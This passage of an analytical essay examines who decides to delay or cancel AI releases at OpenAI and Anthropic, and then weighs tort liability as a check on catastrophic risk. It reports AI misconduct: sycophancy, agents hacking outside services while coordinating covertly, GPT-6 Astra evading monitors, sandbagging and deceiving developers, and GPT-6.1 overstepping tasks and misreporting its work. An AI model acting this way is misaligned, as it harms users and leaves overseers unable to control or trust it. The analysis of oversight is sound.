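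- Tuesday, April 29: Altman announced that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow, as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

The version OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the version people were mocking but left a milder form of the problem in place for months.

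### Which behaviour problems can now block a launch?

Before the April update, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception "more to track overall progress". In the May 2 account, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process.

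The best evidence that OpenAI meant it is the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly over deception, which was on that list. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was also less likely to validate everything users said and pushed back more against delusions.

The record on personality is weaker, with no publicly known case of OpenAI stopping a launch because a model was too flattering or too hard to leave. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This put pressure on the company to loosen the behaviour it had just tightened, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored its testers again.

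*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, alleging among other things that it rushed from release to release without enough safety testing and used sycophancy to increase engagement. The states share lawyers, and long passages in their complaints are identical, so the complaints are closer to one set of allegations than to eight.

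### Removing GPT-4o and bringing it back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

Customers overturned this product decision faster than any lawsuit over ChatGPT had changed anything. The model returned only for subscribers, which suggests that revenue mattered, although the cost of running an extra model for everyone could also explain the limit. Altman announced the reversal, but that doesn't show whether he or Turley made the decision.

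The reversal also had a safety downside. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. The people most upset about losing GPT-4o probably included some who depended on it heavily, and they could now pay to go back to it. But cutting them off suddenly was also risky, as it was with Character.AI's teenagers.

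OpenAI retired several versions of GPT-4o in February 2026, as theinnovationattorney notes in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. The company said few people still chose the model. By then it also faced lawsuits over GPT-4o's behaviour, which gave it a second reason to retire it. User protests had kept the model available for about six more months.

### The case for product control

Product staff know things about a model that nobody can learn in a laboratory. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT in ways that testers don't anticipate, and OpenAI discovered how bad HH was by watching what happened after release. According to the Raine complaint, Altman argued at a TED conference in April 2025 that a company learns to build safe systems by releasing them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low."

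Delaying a release can also harm people. If GPT-5 handles suicidal users better than GPT-4o, every month spent perfecting GPT-5 before release leaves people talking to the worse model. A safety team with an unlimited veto could cause this harm without noticing, because users don't complain about missing a safeguard they never had.

This is a good argument for releasing safety improvements quickly, but a weaker one for letting product staff choose what to measure, because a company learns from a release only if it looks for the right problems. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Altman and other leaders first noticed the problem that March, when users wrote to them about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The company had an enormous amount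 of feedback, but it mostly measured whether people liked the chatbot and came back.

OpenAI could reverse the HH update in about a day, but the stakes weren't low for anyone who had acted on the chatbot's advice over the weekend, since the reversal couldn't undo what they had done.

### A veto or the power to ship?

Product staff have mixed results on the four tests of a veto. In practice, they must be involved because they prepare the launch. But no published rule requires OpenAI to ask for their consent, and Altman's announcement of adult mode surprised many of his employees.

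Product teams can probably delay some releases on their own by not being ready. But none of the public accounts of GPT-4o describes product staff blocking a model that the chief executive wanted to ship, so there's little evidence that they hold a strict veto. In a complaint filed in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. The complaint cites no source for this, but if it's right, product staff propose features and Altman decides.

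OpenAI also doesn't have to record when product staff override others or are overridden themselves. The public knows that OpenAI went ahead with HH despite its testers' doubts because the company chose to admit it. Minor updates don't normally go through the *Preparedness Framework*, so its documentation commitments wouldn't have applied to HH.

The fourth test, what happens when nobody decides, favours product staff most. In May 2024 the launch had a date and a substitute model ready. In April 2025 a vague objection was not enough to stop the launch, and the testers would have needed a formal finding or a senior ally.

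Product staff's power looks more like the ability to make a release happen than a veto. For the April update, OpenAI's own account is grade B evidence that user trials outweighed expert testers. The claim that the product team was responsible is grade C at best, because it depends mostly on unnamed employees. For the 2024 launch, the reports suggest that OpenAI's leaders as a group were responsible.

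Product staff's power to ship is more fragile than a veto, because they can use it only if everyone who could stop the release agrees, stays silent or has no recognised grounds to object. They therefore have the most influence over matters such as a chatbot's tone, which OpenAI's safety framework doesn't cover, and the least when a model may have crossed one of the framework's thresholds.

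## Releases held back over dangerous capabilities or behaviour

Safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have written grounds to object only over severe risk, so a safety veto should be easiest to find among the models those companies held back as too dangerous. Safety staff clearly supplied much of the evidence in these cases, but there is no public record of them stopping a model that the chief executive wanted to release. Neither company has said who made the decision in any of the 2026 cases.

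### Two early cases at OpenAI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, which it released in stages over the rest of the year. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write convincing fake text, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*.

The plan to hold back GPT-2 and the public case for it came from OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark, according to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led the research team that built the model. If the post is right about the policy team, this is a rare case of policy staff deciding to hold back a model. But the source is a personal blog that credited Amodei with the decision in an earlier post and doesn't explain the change. Policy staff also normally defend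 a company's decisions in public, whoever makes them, so this is grade D evidence until a participant confirms it. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The hold did attract publicity, but OpenAI kept it up for months after the headlines had faded.

OpenAI's next language model with public weights was also late. On July 11, 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that the company needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas, because nobody can take weights back once they are out. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5. According to the model card, staff had retrained the larger version to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version didn't reach the "High" threshold.

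SAG therefore had a documented part in clearing gpt-oss, but that doesn't show who asked for the delay. Competition may have contributed, since the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day of Altman's post. There's no direct evidence for this, and the safety tests did take place.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it had publicly judged too risky for general release. The company was worried about hacking and said the model could find thousands of unpatched security holes across every major operating system and browser, according to techtrenches.dev.

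Nolan reported that about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, got access through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing. They could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity, which gave them time to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised to cover the first $100 million of their costs. Early estimates suggested that it could charge them about five times the price of Opus, its previous top model.

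An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the restricted model on the day of the announcement, according to techtrenches.dev. A limited release reduces the number of people with access, but the company depends on all of them to keep others out.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed who there decided to limit Mythos Preview. Under the company's written rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both have to approve relevant release decisions, so either could have forced the limit by refusing to approve a wider release. They may also have agreed from the start, in which case nobody used a veto. Both possibilities are grade D.

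Anthropic may well have been short of computing power. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but told Nolan that the company probably didn't have enough processors to offer such a large model to everyone. A shortage would explain why Anthropic kept the number of users small, but not why it confined them to defensive work, since an attack uses no more computing power than a defence.

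Publicity and the company's coming share sale are harder to dismiss as motives. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, said the approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world", who decide what large companies buy. In late May Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February, and on June 1 it confirmed it had filed confidentially to go public. techtrenches.dev lists these dates but concedes they can't show anyone's intentions.

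But if the limited release was good for business, the product staff may have wanted it too, and the safety reason could still be sincere.

### The government stops Mythos's successor

Ordinary customers first got a model of this class on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as similar in capability to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also made a version without the strict safeguards, called Mythos 5, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*. Dianne Penn, who led product management for Anthropic's research and labs groups, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release.

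Within days the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable, and the company had to take the model offline. The administration said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards. The newsletter *AI #173*, written a week into the halt, objected that no such fix exists. A model that writes secure code well can also recognise flaws in insecure code, so a filter strict enough to block every route to hacking would also remove much of Fable's ability to program.

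This objection is probably too strong if the government only wanted Anthropic to close one particular loophole, but it's a good one if officials expected the model to help defenders and never attackers. Either way, it is clearer who decided on this halt than in any other case in this section, and the decision came from outside the company. The US government, which had mostly relied on requests until then, ordered it.

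None of this shows that the government was responsible for the April limit. Anthropic was already in a public fight with the Trump administration by then, but Nolan doesn't report any official asking it to hold Mythos back. The Pentagon separately banned Mythos, and reaffirmed the ban on September 3, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in

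OpenAI decided for itself how to respond to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which its models also got into four other services that the company hasn't named. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the software agents involved had been leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened.

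One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold. Another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). Astra, the next model due for release, wasn't involved.

OpenAI believes that the safeguards it uses for customers would have prevented the break-in, which happened during internal tests. Even so, the episode must have made safety and security staff much harder to ignore. Since July, when they warn that a model might attack outsiders, they can point to five organisations that OpenAI's models have attacked.

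OpenAI first responded by stopping research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the safeguards, since some of them address dangers that Astra would have posed anyway. But the pause probably was a direct reaction, because OpenAI itself describes it as following the incident.

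### What OpenAI held back, and when

GPT-6 Astra is usually described as one delay. It was several, and they had different causes.

- August 5: At a security conference, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff said that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".
- August 6: After a few days of test results, OpenAI concluded that night that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra.
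- August 7: It announced this finding and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.
- August 18: It disclosed the two-week training pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.
- August 28: It restarted that run.
- September 1: It confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, and judged the safeguards good enough for release.
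- September 3: It released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, with paying customers to follow within days.

The rule OpenAI applied on August 7 requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. As worded, the rule covers a model that "reaches" the threshold. OpenAI was more cautious than the wording required, because it acted when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

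This rule explains only part of the delay. When reporters asked why Astra was a few weeks late, a spokesperson told Forlini that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that OpenAI had then taken extra time to make the launch safe. The break-in therefore started the delay, and the Critical finding extended it.

OpenAI says the training runs it held back longest were for future versions of Astra. Restarting one of them, the large run, on August 28 couldn't have made much difference to GPT-6 Astra, which came out six days later. The decision to restart that run was separate from the decision to lift the hold on GPT-6 Astra, and different people may have made them.

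### What changed before GPT-6 Astra shipped

OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, isolated its test environments more strictly, and monitored everything the model did with tools, along with its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). It also added tests of the model's behaviour that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before most staff got access. Work that didn't comply stayed paused until it did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

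Customers also got a more restricted model. At first, only a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, could use Astra's full hacking abilities. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% succeeded against the model itself, although OpenAI has further filters around it.

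In a test based on the break-in, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted tempting targets nearby, to see whether the models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

Six days after release, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify how this test related to Astra's training and to warn that the absence of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable. The warning was justified. On September 28 the UK's AI Security Institute, as quoted by Jackson, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models, sometimes creating fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to suspect it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret,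 but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

Astra was also harder to supervise than Sol. It was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes got through sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI reported this in its *Safety overview* (2026) on launch day and promised to keep investigating.

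OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model had got worse on one important safety measure. The decision may have been right, since Astra did better than Sol on most of the others. But the test results alone can't have determined it. Somebody had to judge that better behaviour made up for poorer visibility, and the *Preparedness Framework* assigns that judgement to the chief executive or a designee.

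### Who slowed GPT-6 Astra?

Most of the people who explained the slowdown were researchers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Amelia (Mia) Glaese, the research vice president who had taken over the safety teams in July, presented the new safeguards to reporters, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Altman defended the pause on X, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

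OpenAI's three posts about Astra between August 7 and September 1 don't mention SAG or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and don't name anyone who made a decision. Under the framework, SAG should have assessed whether Astra had crossed a threshold, which is grade D evidence that it took part. There is no evidence that it disagreed with Altman or the research leaders.

By August 18, OpenAI had recently lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, along with its head of ethics and two other prominent safety figures, Axios reported. A depleted team with a new boss isn't in a good position to force a delay on its superiors. But the departures may have given the remaining staff leverage. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If the company's leaders agreed with him, staff influenced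 the decision by threatening to leave or by being likely to, a power that no framework lists.

Government pressure may explain why OpenAI announced its slowdown, but it is a weaker explanation for the slowdown itself. TechSpot noted that the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. But Dalton had described the slowdown on August 5, before that threat.

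A shortage of computing power is an even poorer explanation. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that the company used more than 100,000 processors to train Astra. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, and the company applied similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. A company short of computing power would have looked for an excuse that used less of it.

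OpenAI did have commercial reasons to be seen as careful. It was preparing to sell shares and regarded defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so its warning about Astra's formidable hacking ability also served as advertising. But the warning could have served that purpose without the pause, which OpenAI says caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The stated reason is the best supported of these explanations, with a grade of B for the company as a whole. Which individual made the decision remains undetermined.

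### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October, and expected it to do longer tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, who had succeeded Heidecke as head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026).

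One evaluation tested whether GPT-6.1 was honest about its own work, and the model sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. The other tested whether it stayed within authorised tasks. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model carried on without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

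GPT-6.1 was more likely than GPT-6 to overstep its instructions and less likely to report it. The combination is worse than either failing alone, because a user who is told that an assistant overstepped can undo the damage, and an assistant that stays within its instructions can do only limited harm even if it misreports its actions.

Deception isn't one of the three dangers that the *Preparedness Framework* tracks, so the formal basis for the cancellation isn't obvious. One possibility is OpenAI's promise in May 2025 to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. The other is the framework itself. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it wrote that its safeguards had to prevent unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by customers. A new version that was just as good at hacking and more inclined to exceed its instructions would have weakened that protection. If that was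 the basis, the framework did apply, and SAG should have made a recommendation to Altman or his designee.

Whether it did isn't public. Neither Jackson nor The News International mentions SAG or the SSC, or says who made the decision. Jain is the named source for the reason, which is grade B evidence that safety tests led to the cancellation but only grade D evidence that she had the power to cancel.

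OpenAI released GPT-6 although it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but less than four weeks later it cancelled GPT-6.1 for being more deceptive and harder to keep within bounds. A rule against releasing any model that gets worse on a safety measure would have stopped both. OpenAI may have a pass mark for behaviour tests but none for monitoring, in which case whoever set that mark had a large share of the decision. Or someone may have weighed each model as a whole. The public evidence fits both explanations, but the first arrangement would give safety staff much more power.

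### Other reasons to cancel it

Jackson expected some people to claim that OpenAI had scrapped the launch to excite investors and the public, but said investors had been responding badly to talk of safety problems. Users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. The timing was also bad for a publicity stunt, because the news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it would normally want to show off its best work.

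Fear of bad publicity is a more plausible explanation. The press had just reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed Australian government medical data and that the company seemingly hadn't told officials for weeks. Another incident, caused by a model OpenAI knew was less obedient, would have been very hard to defend. A communications chief and a safety chief could have given Altman the same advice that week for different reasons. The test results would have mattered to both, so this explanation adds to the stated one.

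The coming share sale could have been a reason either to release or to cancel, since investors dislike both lost revenue and scandals. California's lawsuit over the break-in came in November, too late to explain a decision made in September. There is no sign of a government request. The British institute's critical report on GPT-6 appeared on the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, and OpenAI may have known about it in advance. But GPT-6 was already on sale, and OpenAI didn't withdraw it.

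Saving computing power can't be ruled out entirely as a motive, since cancelling a launch frees the machines that would have run the model. But customers would presumably have used GPT-6.1 in place of GPT-6, so the saving might have been small. OpenAI also intended to keep working with the same underlying model and fix its behaviour. It released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, within about two months of the cancellation, which suggests that it was trying to repair a fault, as it had said, and hadn't lost interest in the product.

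### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, but disclosed this only at the start of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

In mid-August, Anthropic had published a 186-page report arguing that its most capable models didn't require a pause as long as it followed the report's safeguards. Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to stop some of its work and concluded that OpenAI had been the first to back down. Given the dates, Anthropic was quite possibly pausing some training at the time. The report and the pause are consistent if the report covered models already in use and the pause applied to models still in training. But anyone who compared the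 two companies' caution in August from their announcements probably misjudged Anthropic.

### Anthropic's pauses in November

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that block misuse. It had also delayed pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend).

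Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and added that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Amodei argued that a six-week delay is long for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind. Its effect on danger may be much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this postponement.

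The estimate is so low because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. By January its staff will have found better methods for training the new model, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

Lifland thinks more highly of a third measure. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. His group predicts that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The wait is shorter than the pretraining delay but recurs with every such model. Whoever controls how Anthropic uses its models internally may therefore matter more to people worried about catastrophe than whoever controls the release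 date.

### Was it a real pause?

A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and needed its computers for the next stage of their training, which would make the "delay" an ordinary gap in the schedule. Another reader replied that the essay describes other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Anthropic wouldn't have had to move anyone for a gap it had planned. That's a reasonable answer, though only the company's schedules from before November could settle the question.

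Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the essay appeared, so it can't have announced the delay to attract buyers for the offering. It may have preferred to publish the news after the offering, but that would explain the essay's date and not the delay.

Publicity was an acknowledged purpose of the delay. Amodei proposed five principles for new laws and presented Anthropic's actions as a demonstration that it believed in them. He wrote this as power in Washington was about to change hands and calls for restrictions on AI were growing. The delay looks more like an attempt to influence what the government does next than a concession to government pressure. That motive doesn't make the delay fake, because a demonstration that required no sacrifice would persuade few legislators.

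Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical of Anthropic's account of its own record. He grants that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances dictate its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. His warning is fair for any hold that a company calls voluntary, and the Fable order shows that Anthropic doesn't always get to choose.

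### Did safety staff decide, or persuade?

| Case | Who explained it | Who decided | Rival explanation that fits best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Policy team | Possibly the policy team (grade D) | Publicity |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Altman | Undetermined | A competitor's release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Undetermined; the rules point to Amodei and the RSO | Scarce computing power, good publicity |
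| Fable 5 halt | US government | US government (grade C) | None needed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Research leaders and Altman | Undetermined; the rules point to Altman or a designee | Keeping staff, reputation for care |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Head of safety systems | Undetermined; the rules point to Altman or a designee | Fear of another scandal |
| Anthropic's November pauses | Amodei | Probably Amodei, perhaps with others (grade D) | Influence on new laws |

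Amodei's own writing suggests that Anthropic's staff influence release decisions by persuading him rather than by holding a veto. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that over the last few months he had "become convinced" that the company needed to slow the growth of its models' abilities. His staff may well have convinced him, since they ran the tests and investigated the incidents, but if he had to be convinced, he could have refused.

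It is less clear who holds the veto at OpenAI, because the company has started to build refusals into its procedures. If a model fails one of the new blocking tests, staff can't use it internally until something changes. Safety staff would usually have to ask Altman for a delay, but now anyone who wants to proceed has to ask for an exception. How much power this gives safety staff depends on who sets the pass marks and who can waive them, and OpenAI doesn't name either.

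None of these cases clearly tests a veto, because none involved a known disagreement among company leaders. Altman and Amodei both publicly defended their companies' decisions, and there's no report of a product chief or research leader pushing to release any of the models.

SAG's recommendation on GPT-6.1 could settle much of this. If SAG recommended against release, the date of its recommendation would show whether it came before the decision to cancel. Employees who asked for the summary of that recommendation may already know whether Altman followed it.

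## Where liability and reputation part from catastrophic risk

Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity leads a company to the same decision as concern about catastrophe when the company can afford to pay for the harm and others can easily trace it back. This fear is a poor guide to the largest dangers, because no company can lose more than it owns. It can also hinder safety work by giving staff a reason not to record dangers and the company a reason to promise little.

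It matters whether a lawyer or a safety team holds the veto, even if both do their jobs perfectly. A general counsel who protects the company from every lawsuit it could realistically lose may still approve a release that the public would want to stop.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes, so the threat of damages deters it too little. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats that harm as if it were $30,000, since a court can't take more than that. The paper's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

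In the model, a possible injurer chooses a level of care x, measured by its cost. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, and an accident does harm worth L. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)·L

Now suppose the injurer has assets y, smaller than L, must pay for any accident, and is indifferent to risk as such. That injurer minimises

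x + p(x)·y

Each extra dollar of care saves the injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer spends too little on care. If y is small enough, the injurer takes no care.

That is the result under strict liability, where the injurer pays for every accident, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if they took less than due care. This gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to be careful, because taking due care removes its liability completely.

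Suppose a company with $30 billion could cause $100 billion of harm, and a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of this from 0.2% to 0.1%. The safeguard is worthwhile for society because it prevents $100 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it reduces the company's expected liability by only $30 million (0.1% of $30 billion), so the company doesn't buy it. If courts treat the safeguard as due care under a negligence rule, it removes the company's entire expected liability of $60 million (0.2% of $30 billion), so the company buys it.

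But under a negligence rule, a company that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so it has no financial reason to consider whether to do the dangerous thing at all. In Shavell's model, such companies engage in risky activities too often, even when they could afford the damages. An AI company's lawyers might correctly advise that it has tested a model thoroughly enough to avoid liability, but that doesn't settle whether the model should be released.

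A company can also influence how much a court could collect from it. Che and Spier (2005), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, modelled an entrepreneur who funds a risky business with senior debt, which lenders recover in a bankruptcy before accident victims get anything. For a fixed amount of borrowing, senior debt gives the entrepreneur more reason to take precautions than junior debt or outside shareholders would. But the entrepreneur takes on too much senior debt and then takes less care. An AI company's market value therefore probably overstates what its victims could recover.

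### An invented release

A company's expected payment for a harm is roughly

chance of the harm × chance that a court holds the company liable × the smaller of the damage and the company's assets

Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm to society is $1 billion. The company has an even chance of escaping liability, perhaps because nobody could prove which model was responsible. Its expected payment is 1/10,000 × 1/2 × $500 billion, or $25 million.

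The release also carries a 30% chance that the company will have to pay a $100 million claim, say for false statements about real people. The expected cost is $30 million. The general counsel therefore has slightly more reason to worry about the false statements than about the catastrophe, although the catastrophe's expected harm to society is more than 30 times greater.

A delay long enough to remove both dangers would cost the company $200 million and save it only $55 million in expected payments, so the company releases without waiting. Society would be better off with the delay, which would save it over $1 billion.

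The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out the smaller claim. In the row with smaller disasters, they are also more likely, so the expected total stays the same.

| Assumption | Expected harm to society | Company's expected payment | Company's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | $1 billion | $25 million | Ship |
| Liability is certain | $1 billion | $50 million | Ship |
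| Company is worth $5 trillion | $1 billion | $250 million | Wait |
| Catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance | $10 billion | $250 million | Wait |
| Harm of $100 billion with a 1 in 100 chance | $1 billion | $500 million | Wait |
| Delay costs $20 million | $1 billion | $25 million | Wait |

Society would wait in every row. With the original numbers, the company would wait only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 1 in 1,250, while society would wait if it were above 1 in 50,000. Liability works much better for the $100 billion disasters, because the company can pay for them.

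The calculation is crude. It assumes executives care only about money, but they would have to live through the catastrophe too. The company might also be destroyed without a court judgment against it, which would raise its expected loss to the $50 million in the second row.

Probabilities this small are also guesses. The company would choose to wait if the safety team put the chance at 1 in 1,000, and even society would prefer a release if the team put it at 1 in 100,000. Whoever supplies the estimate may have more real authority over this release than the lawyer or the chief executive.

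### Punitive damages for a disaster that hasn't happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, to make companies pay for catastrophic risk in advance. Weil notes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. Weil therefore argues that courts should "pull forward" that liability into smaller cases by awarding punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation.

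Suppose the weakness in the invented company's model also has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a smaller accident, with $100 million of damage. If the court adds $50 billion in punitive damages, the expected punitive payment is $1 billion, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe. The company can afford $50 billion, so it takes the threat seriously and prefers the $200 million delay. (This assumes that the company would certainly lose in court. If it had an even chance of winning, the award would have to double.)

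In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil also objects that current law requires plaintiffs to prove negligence. He prefers strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where whoever does it pays for injuries even after taking reasonable precautions.

He would also require companies to carry more liability insurance as a model's potentially dangerous abilities increase, according to Harvard Law School's announcement of his talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Shavell (2005) had already analysed this kind of remedy in general, looking at minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance for people who might otherwise be unable to pay.

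Compulsory insurance could give an outside insurer a veto over AI releases. If a company legally needed a policy, it would have to wait to release a model until an insurer agreed to cover it. No executive could override a refusal, although the company could try another insurer.

Weil concedes that the punitive damages give companies a strong reason to eliminate warning shots, the smaller accidents that trigger a payment, even if doing so doesn't make catastrophe less likely. In the example, better monitoring might cut the chance of the smaller accident from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 without reducing the chance of catastrophe. The expected punitive payment would fall from $1 billion to $100 million, and the company would release the system.

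Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the uninsurable risk. That's the right condition, but a judge would have to hear experts hired by each side and then decide which safeguards make a catastrophe that has never happened less likely.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung object more broadly that tort law has a limited ability to govern frontier AI and should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate it properly. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the core problem, that AI companies create risks for other people. A company that expects to pay for those risks can also look for the cheapest way to reduce them, and it knows its own models better than a regulator does. But a regulator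 can demand a safeguard before anything goes wrong, while Weil's scheme works best if a smaller accident is likely to come before a catastrophe. For catastrophes, the regulator's advantage probably matters more, though that depends on how often small accidents precede large ones.

According to Weil, most objections come from people who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that legislators would adopt his proposals. The doubt about legislators seems justified, because the punitive award in the example is 500 times the damage and Weil describes current law as far too restrictive for what he wants.

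### What bad publicity punishes

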